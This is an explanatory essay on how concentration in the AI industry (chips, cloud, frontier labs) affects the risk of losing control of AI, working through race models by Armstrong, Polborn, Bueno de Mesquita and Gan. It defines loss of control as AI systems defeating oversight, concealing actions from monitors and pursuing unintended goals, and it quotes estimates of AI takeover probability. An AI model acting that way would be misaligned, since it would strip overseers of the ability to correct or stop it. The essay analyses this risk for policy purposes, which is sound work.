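# Does Concentration in the AI Industry Raise or Lower the Risk of Losing Control?

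## What market concentration and loss of control mean

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead at the end of 2026, and a larger group of mostly American and Chinese developers follows some months behind. Researchers and officials discuss the danger that people might lose control of AI systems, and the danger that a few companies or governments might use them to gain power over everyone else. The number of developers, their size, and the gaps in capability between them could affect both dangers.

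### Two different dangers

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot correct or stop them. A chatbot that insults a customer acts against its developer's intentions, but the developer still has control because it can quickly withdraw the chatbot. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, gives a similar definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

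Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires three conditions. The systems need capabilities that could defeat oversight, such as long-range planning and concealing their actions from monitors. They also need a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, either because somebody directs them to or because training produced goals that nobody intended. And people have to deploy them where they can do damage, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to run code. Market structure could affect all three conditions by changing how quickly capabilities arrive, how much safety effort (money, computing power, staff and time) developers devote to making systems less dangerous, and how freely customers grant permissions.

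Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgement predates several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. Their assessment also left out a slower, passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control, without any system resisting them. Arguments about market structure mostly concern the active form.

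Power is concentrated when a small group of people can make society's important decisions without effective checks. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. In their extreme case, AI lets one actor or a small group acquire such power and use it to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. This can happen while the AI systems work exactly as their owners intend, for example if a general uses obedient machines to stage a coup. It therefore differs from a loss of control, after which no human directs the systems.

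Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of an industry's sales, computing power or capability. An industry can be concentrated without any concentration of political power. Boeing and Airbus build nearly all of the world's large passenger jets, but neither decides who governs the United States or France, and regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019. Conversely, one party holds political power in China, while dozens of carmakers there are fighting a price war over electric cars.

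The same separation is possible in AI. Stead and Hobbs describe one route to power in which a government combines AI with its security services to repress its citizens. Such a government could buy its AI in a perfectly competitive market. But they also describe a route in which market concentration does lead to power, where a company's infrastructure has become so indispensable that the company can dictate terms to governments.

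### Which part of the industry is concentrated

The claim that "AI is concentrated" can refer to at least five layers, and the picture differs from one to the next.

The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the processors that AI runs on, had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

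The next stage is cloud computing, where large technology companies install the chips in data centres, use some of them and rent out the rest. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the top American cloud companies.

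Frontier developers, often called labs, are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some, such as Google DeepMind, belong to companies that own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets it mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google is therefore both a rival of Anthropic and one of its main suppliers, so it is hard to say how many competitors are truly independent. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI hardware at the end of 2025.

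Services are the layer where customers buy access to a model. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own machines and sell access to them, so several sellers can offer the same model. Open-weight models can have even more sellers, because their developers publish the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone with suitable hardware to run.

The last layer is control over how people use the models. A developer that keeps its weights private can set rules, watch for misuse and cut off a customer, although customers still choose the tasks. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this control because it cannot recall the copies. This layer directly affects loss of control, since who can stop a misbehaving system depends on who holds the weights and runs the machines, which may not be the company that trained it.

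### Counting firms, shares and leads

The simplest measure of concentration is the number of firms, but it counts large and small firms equally. Economists therefore often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. A monopoly has an index of 100², or 10,000. A market of *n* equally sized firms has an index of 10,000 divided by *n*.

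| Market shares (%) | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Six equal firms | 6 × 16.67² | 1,667 |
| Three equal firms | 3 × 33.33² | 3,333 |
| 60, 20 and 20 | 3,600 + 400 + 400 | 4,400 |

Two of these markets have three firms, but the lopsided one is more concentrated by this measure because squaring gives its large firm extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by its score of 4,400 gives about 2.3, so it is as concentrated as a market with about 2.3 equal firms. The merger guidelines that American antitrust agencies issued in 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

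On the figures above, Nvidia alone contributes 83², or 6,889, to the index for chips. The five big owners of computing power contribute at least 1,008 to the index for data centres, the total if they split their 71% evenly. The true figure is higher, because their holdings are unequal and other owners add to it. Chips therefore look far more concentrated than data centres, though the comparison is loose because the chip figure is based on a quarter's sales and the data centre figure on a stock of hardware.

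The index doesn't measure how far ahead one lab is. A market of three labs with a third of sales each scores 3,333 whether their models are equally capable or one lab is a year ahead and charges more. The lead, meaning the distance in time or capability between the most advanced developer and the next, therefore needs its own measure. It may matter more than the index in a race, where arriving before rivals raises a developer's chance of a large prize. Capability is also hard to include in the index because it has no natural unit in which a lab could hold a 40% share.

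### The frontier in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. When it introduced the current version on 27 October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50.

Three weeks later, the top scores were closer together. Anthropic's newest model led with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62, five more than its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the company's fourth model in seven weeks, was third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Google had cut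 its gap to the leader from eight points to four, even though the leading score had risen by seven.

Other tests produce other rankings, because three companies are close enough that the choice of tasks decides which one leads. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026). That gap is small, since the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is roughly eight points (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 1 June 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

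A lab's computing power is a poor guide to its rank on the Intelligence Index. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had the most computing power among the labs at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI. Anthropic topped the index less than a year later, though it may have caught up in computing power by then.

Open-weight models trail proprietary ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days back from each open-weight model to the first publicly available proprietary model that matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI estimated in June that the lag for the year so far was about four months, and Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

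The gap also depends on how hard the test is. When Artificial Analysis moved to its current, harder index, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. These numbers all compare public models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, so any lab's real lead, over open-weight models or over its closest rival, could be longer than the published figures.

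### What makes entry costly

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several can. In their account, a newcomer to the frontier has to pay most of its costs before it earns anything, because training a model is a large fixed cost while serving one more customer costs little. The average cost therefore falls as sales grow, which gives big developers an advantage over small ones. One company can also make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can make one each. Talent, data and computing power are scarce, and early movers have already secured much of them. Behind the frontier, Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition.

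The fixed costs have since risen sharply. *Neural Network Effects*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, put the cost of a frontier model's main training run at hundreds of millions of dollars in late 2024. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about ninety times the 2023 rate. Anthropic's figures cover serving customers as well as training, so they overstate the price of a single model, but an entrant that wants to stay at the frontier needs money on that scale.

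Established labs can cover some of their costs with revenue from customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. A new developer without revenue has to persuade investors to cover all of its costs.

The AI market tends towards monopoly but has not become one so far. According to the INET essay, 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4 by October 2024, but GPT-4 dates from early 2023, so this count is a poor measure of how many companies were at the frontier. At the end of 2026, at least three companies are at the frontier. The essay argues that a feedback loop could still tip the market, with the leading lab using its own AI to develop the next generation faster and pulling away from the others. In that case its lead would grow first, and sales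 shares might take some time to reflect it.

### External harm and Nash equilibrium

One example illustrates two economic ideas that recur in arguments about how market structure affects safety. Two bakeries on the same street each decide whether to open on Sundays. If both stay closed, each earns 100 a week. If only one opens, it earns 120 and the other earns 70. If both open, they split the Sunday customers, pay extra wages and earn 90 each.

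A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Both bakeries opening is an equilibrium, because a bakery that closed alone would drop from 90 to 70. Both staying closed is not an equilibrium, because either could go from 100 to 120 by opening. The bakeries therefore end up with 90 each, although they would have 100 each if both stayed closed. Neither can fix this alone, but a common rule, in this case a law that closes all bakeries on Sundays, would make both better off.

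Suppose the Sunday deliveries wake the neighbours at four in the morning. This is external harm, meaning damage to people who neither made nor bought the product. It doesn't affect either bakery's earnings, so it doesn't change the equilibrium, however bad it gets. Bread that made customers ill would reduce a bakery's earnings, because those customers would go elsewhere.

A developer whose coding assistant deletes a client's files loses that client. A severe loss of control, however, would mostly harm people who had no dealings with the developer, and the developer would pay for their losses only if courts, regulators or public anger forced it to.

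### Three senses of independence

People who treat market concentration and loss of control as separate problems may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that market concentration and loss of control mean different things, which is true by definition. A company can keep or lose control of its AI systems whether it is a monopolist or one of twenty small competitors.

Whatever makes the AI industry more or less concentrated may also change the chance of losing control. Vipra and Korinek give reasons to think concentration could either lower or raise that chance. An industry with fewer producers may take better account of safety risks, because competition can push firms to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. But an economy that runs on one model, or a few, has the same weaknesses everywhere.

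The third claim is that a government can change one risk without changing the other. This could be false even if the two risks had largely separate causes. Breaking up a dominant lab would create new rivals, and merging several labs to end a race would create a more powerful organisation, so either measure might change both risks. But another tool, such as a safety duty that binds every developer, might reduce the risk of losing control under any market structure.

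Definitions alone cannot show whether the two risks share causes or whether policy can adjust them separately, so both questions still need to be tested against economic models and the record of how firms behave.

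## Why adding competitors can reduce safety effort

An AI developer that spends an extra month on testing may finish behind a rival that skips it. If finishing first is valuable enough, every developer has a reason to test less, and all of them can end up less careful than any would have been alone. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this argument into a small mathematical model. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and later work on AI races often starts from its model.

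### A race between teams

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which it does with probability 1 − *s*.

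The maximum *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If *μ* is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. If *μ* is 4, dropping all precautions helps only a quarter as much as that move.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

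Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the most capable team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up doesn't try to overtake if losing is worth at least as much as winning, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

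Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk. When *μ* is no larger than *e*, it is:

risk = 1 − *μ* / (*e*(*n* + 1))

When *μ* is larger than *e*, some leads are more than big enough for complete safety. The formula then needs an extra term, which stops the safety level from exceeding 1:

risk = 1 − *μ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ)

With *μ* and the enmity *e* both at 1, the risk is 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. The table also gives the risk for two larger values of *μ*, with *e* still at 1.

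| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 4 | 23% | 45% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attempts more realistic figures with a different model.

The number of teams matters here only because it affects the lead. When more teams draw their capabilities from the same range, the top two tend to be closer together. The average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. A new team that ranks third or lower doesn't affect the risk. If a merged team is only as capable as its stronger half, a merger between two teams outside the top two wouldn't affect the risk either, but a merger between the top two would reduce it by widening the lead. Both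 mergers would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so the index is a poor guide to risk in this model.

### Hostility and information

Halving enmity has the same effect on the full-information risk as doubling *μ*. When *μ* is 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67% to 42% for two teams, and from 83% to 67% for five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

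Another way to reduce it is to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyses a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. The winner then gains less over the losers, which works like lower enmity. Suppose developers with an enmity of 1 pledge half the prize to causes they value 60% as much as their own profits. Under the paper's formula, their effective enmity falls to 0.625. With *μ* at 1, the risk falls to 49% for two teams and 73% for five.

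Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Under those conditions, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, however many rivals it has. Winning rather than losing is worth *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI would then be ε more likely to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. With *μ* and *e* at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five, both lower than with full information.

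If each team knows only its own capability, making all capabilities public can raise or lower the risk. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

The finding that information is dangerous depends on the assumption that the tiniest advantage guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between two developers in which the outcome is partly random. Public knowledge leads developers to cut corners if they learn that they are close, and to compete less if they learn that they are far apart. The reduction in competition is stronger when small advantages are less decisive, and public knowledge is then often safer than private knowledge. Real developers are somewhere between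 fully public and fully private knowledge, since public tests compare the models they have released but not the ones they keep private.

### When another competitor lowers the risk

Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that extra teams add danger. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, because strong ones expect to win anyway. The most capable team always wins, so a disaster requires every team to be fairly weak, and that becomes less likely as teams are added. But adding teams also leads each team to take more risk at any given capability, because it faces more rivals.

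With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 3, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 8% to 17%. With a *μ* of 5, the same change lowers it from 3% to 1.3%. The effect reverses at a *μ* of about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%, so the exception is little reassurance about the dangerous races that people worry about.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who each decide how loosely to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make a product stronger, but loosening them past an unknown threshold causes a catastrophe for everyone. Whether the group crosses that threshold depends on the developer with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and a stronger product gives a developer a better chance of winning.

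In Polborn's model, a single developer would be careful, two competitors are the most dangerous case, and adding more competitors reduces the risk. Polborn gives a numerical example in which winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, and risk rises in proportion to looseness. When product strength has a moderate influence on who wins, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% with two developers, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. When the formula makes strength ten times as influential, the chance is 42% with two developers and 32% with five.

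The two models give different results mainly because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness can cause a catastrophe. In the no-information version of Armstrong's model, a team's precautions matter only if it wins. Adding rivals makes that less likely, so cutting corners is less likely to lead to catastrophe but still raises the team's chance of winning by the same amount. In Polborn's model, a careless developer can trigger the catastrophe even if it would have lost the competition. Adding rivals therefore doesn't remove the danger of being careless, but it makes a slightly stronger product less likely to decide whether the developer wins.

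Polborn's assumption seems more realistic if several developers have systems that could escape control at the same time. Armstrong's fits a world in which the first system to arrive determines the outcome. But Polborn's result holds only if no developer values the prize more than avoiding the catastrophe, and if the developers settle on the least dangerous of several possible equilibria, which always include complete recklessness by everyone. The developer keenest to win also sets the level of risk for all, so a newcomer keener than the incumbents could still raise it. The model uses one threshold for all developers, so extra developers don't add separate chances of an accident.

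### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Polborn later worked on a different model, in which a more divided industry is more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first. Safety work delays its AGI but lowers the chance that it causes a catastrophe, which the paper calls doom.

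If a fixed amount of resources is divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed because it has more rivals to beat. The industry as a whole then spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and the probability of doom once it arrives is higher.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, the number of firms above which a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI changes from positive to negative. Firms race even when the expected payoff is negative.

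Suppose, for example, that winning safely is worth 100 to a firm and doom costs it 300. If the risk of doom is 20%, winning is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20. If extra competitors push the risk to 30%, winning is worth 70 − 90, or −20. Each firm would now prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while an equally careless rival wins can expect −90, because it would still suffer the doom and could not win the prize, so it does better by racing. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. The article suggests that it may help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

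Giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the critical size and more dangerous above it.

The switch may occur because a firm cares about when AGI arrives as well as about beating its rivals. Below the critical size, it expects to benefit from AGI and wants it soon. Extra computing power brings AGI closer anyway, so the firm can put a larger share into safety. Above the critical size, it expects AGI to leave it worse off, which gives it some reason to go slowly. But when everyone has more computing power, AGI will come soon whatever one firm does, so holding back achieves less and the wish to beat rivals has more influence.

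Limits on computing power, a popular proposal for slowing AI, could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A cautious public project or believable commitments by firms to go slower could also help. Dziuda's combination would deliberately concentrate the industry, so it could reduce the risk of losing control while increasing the power of whoever runs the remaining firms.

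The result about dividing the industry assumes a fixed pool of resources, so it applies most directly when a new firm takes chips and researchers from existing ones. But the leading labs have access to only part of the world's AI hardware, so a newcomer with new money can buy hardware that would otherwise have been used for office software or video streaming. This increases both the number of firms and the total resources available for frontier development, and the fixed-pool result alone isn't enough to predict the combined effect.

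### Which assumptions drive the results

All of these models need winning to be worth more than losing, but the gap doesn't have to be large. In Polborn's example with two developers, the prize is worth only a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, yet the risk still reaches 42% when product strength strongly influences who wins. In Armstrong's model, enmity measures the gap, and with full information the risk disappears as enmity approaches zero. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that later entrants sometimes do better than the pioneer, because they can learn from its research and know more about the market and the regulations. They also note that AI development may have no finish line, and that developers might compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as they have so far. This would still reward speed, especially when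 the gaps between developers are small, but losing one round would matter less if a developer could win the next.

The direct trade-off between speed and safety also matters, but it can be weaker than in Armstrong's model, where each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. Askell and colleagues need only assume that safety work speeds a company up less than something else it could have bought with the same money. Even that may be false for some kinds of safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and that fierce competition should encourage firms to prevent many types of accident. For example, a coding assistant that no longer deletes files by mistake is both safer and easier to sell. However, the paper also argues that companies neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks.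 The race models fit that research better than they fit routine reliability work.

Armstrong's model also makes a monopolist look unusually safe, because the only drawback of safety in the model is that a team may fall behind its rivals. A team without rivals therefore has no reason to accept any risk. A real monopolist would still have to pay for testing and would lose revenue during a delay. The model can explain why rivalry makes a developer less careful, but it isn't evidence that a monopolist would be careful enough.

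The assumption that firms are identical is less important to the argument. In Armstrong's model, teams have the same enmity and the same range of possible capabilities, but they end up with different capabilities, and large differences make the race safer. Polborn lets developers value the prize differently and finds that only the developer that values it most matters.

Real developers can also react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes the models of Armstrong and of Bueno de Mesquita as static games, in which firms decide only once. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race over at least five rounds. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development moved a player forward one and a half. Unsafe development also gave a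 larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players were about equally reckless whether the maximum was 60% or 90%. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival did, and tended to be more reckless when behind than ahead. This is modest evidence that the lead matters to people as well as in theory. However, the researchers had not planned these analyses, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show how adding a third would change their behavior.

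Firms race even when winning has a negative expected value because disaster is assumed to strike everyone, including firms that drop out. If disaster hurt only the firm that caused it, a firm in the numerical example above could drop out and get 0, which is better than −20. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of investment under uncertainty. It finds a "suicide region" in which firms deploy AI as quickly as possible, even though they expect to lose by it, because staying out wouldn't protect them from the catastrophe.

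In Armstrong's model, teams also choose less safety because a rival's disaster would harm them too. Five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, with an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. If losers fared as well after the winner's disaster as after its success, the same calculation would give a safety level of 0.7 and a 30% risk. Teams would have less to fear from losing, because a careless winner could no longer harm them. But if a disaster harmed only outsiders, even a monopolist would have no selfish reason to prevent it.

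### Why drug companies do not race to the bottom

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, industry standards, lawsuits and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Together these pressures set a minimum level of safety that competition can't easily lower.

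In Armstrong's model, if a regulator could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.8 for every team, the risk of disaster would be no more than 20%, however many teams competed. The number of competitors would still affect how far teams went beyond the minimum, but it would matter much less. This doesn't refute the race models, but it limits their conclusions to industries where nobody enforces a high enough standard.

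Askell and colleagues doubt that the existing pressures are strong enough for AI. Customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, just as airline passengers can't inspect a plane's software. Developers and regulators also have trouble measuring safety, so a regulator may set the minimum standard too low or too high. An AI company can often move to another country if one government's rules are strict.

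Liability is also weaker when the possible harm is enormous, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster costs the company nothing extra. A developer that suddenly pulled years ahead of the others might also become too powerful for courts to enforce a judgment against it. Askell and colleagues conclude that in this case, safety measures before a system's release, such as industry standards or international oversight, may work better than lawsuits and lost sales afterwards.

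## How much the number of labs matters in a calibrated model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has quantified the race between labs in months and percentages. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, several labs in one country compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of control. Each lab has its own computing power, so a new lab doesn't reduce the amount available to the others, as it would in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where labs draw on a fixed pool.

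### The value of a month

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so progress accelerates.

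Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines the hazard in the same takeoff model as the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Part of the danger comes from operating an AI model and grows with the time it is in use. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range, which a lab at full speed crosses in about the last three months of an 18-month takeoff.

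The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.386 means a probability of 75%.

Delay has two opposite effects on this total. Each month of safety research adds knowledge that lowers all later hazard by about 8%, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches any given capability. But it also spends longer operating dangerous models. The value of a month, *V*, is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay.

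When labs spend half their computing power on capability research, taking a month longer removes 0.108 of cumulative hazard through extra knowledge and adds 0.026 through extra exposure. The net reduction, calculated before rounding, is 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3% a month. If every lab took a month longer, cumulative hazard would fall from 1.386 to 1.303, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. *V* is smaller for labs that are already slow, because they have less hazard left to remove.

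All of this depends on safety research producing knowledge. If it produced none, delay would only lengthen the exposure, *V* would be negative, and labs would have no reason to slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

### When a racing lab accepts delay

Suppose one of *N* identical labs considers finishing a month later while its rivals keep their pace. Each lab contributes one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so this lab's delay lowers the total by *V*/*N*. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out every lab's value, so the delay raises the lab's own expected payoff by the same proportion, *V*/*N*.

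But the lab also has to wait a month longer for its payoff, which reduces the payoff's value at the monthly discount rate *r*, and it becomes less likely to win the prize. If there is no catastrophe, every lab has a business worth *B*, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e to the power *κ*, so *κ* measures how strongly winning the prize depends on speed.

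When the labs are level, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning the prize, and a month's delay lowers that chance by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Each lab's expected payoff is Π/*N* + *B*. The lower chance of winning reduces this payoff by a fraction *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The lab accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle that *V* has to reach, and the race settles at the speed where *V* exactly equals it:

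*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

For three labs, Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, *κ* at 0.075 and the prize at three times *B*, which makes *π* equal to 0.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals then has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. The term *Nr* is 0.75% and the prize term is 7.5%, so a racing lab accepts a month of delay only if *V* is at least 8.25%.

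Under a common rule, all labs slow down together. None falls behind, and the industry counts all of the hazard it removes, so a month of delay is worthwhile whenever *V* is at least *r*, or 0.25%. The hurdle for racing labs is 33 times as high. Neither hurdle includes the harm to people outside the industry or what customers lose by waiting for better models, so the common rule is best for the labs but not necessarily for the public.

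### From two labs to five

The formula gives a hurdle of 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. A higher hurdle means more research and a shorter takeoff.

| Labs | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
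| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

In this model, a third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk, and a fourth adds only 6. A fifth adds nothing, because four labs already devote everything to research except the 5% reserved for safety.

How strongly the prize depends on speed matters about as much as the number of labs. If it depended half as strongly, three labs would take 29.4 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%, slightly lower than with two labs and the original dependence on speed. Customers who switch easily to a better model that arrives later could weaken this dependence without any merger.

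With a single lab, the prize term disappears and the hurdle is 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. Like Armstrong's model, Gan's makes a monopolist look too safe, because its labs care only about what they have at the end of the takeoff. In the model, a monopolist can wait 69 months without losing any sales.

The 6% risk under a common rule is also hard to reach if a foreign rival keeps going. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, roughly the time a rival might need to catch up, the best common rule still leaves a 47% risk, which is only a little better than having two labs instead of three.

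### What the percentages rest on

The 75% for three racing labs is an assumption from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group describes itself as highly uncertain and offers its figures "for the sake of example". It assumes an 18-month takeoff and three companies, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed and a chance of around 40% under regulation that caps each company's risk.

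Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses the value of *κ* that makes three labs do so. The whole row for three labs therefore consists of inputs, from which the model calculates the other rows.

The real research share could be higher than the model assumes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the assumptions with Anthropic's figures. The model assumes that paying customers account for 45% of spending on computing power, but there they account for at most 27% to 38%. If three racing labs spent 75% on capability research instead of 50%, the risk would be 79%, and if they spent 25% it would be 66%. An error in the assumed research share therefore changes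 the result less than an error in the assumed danger.

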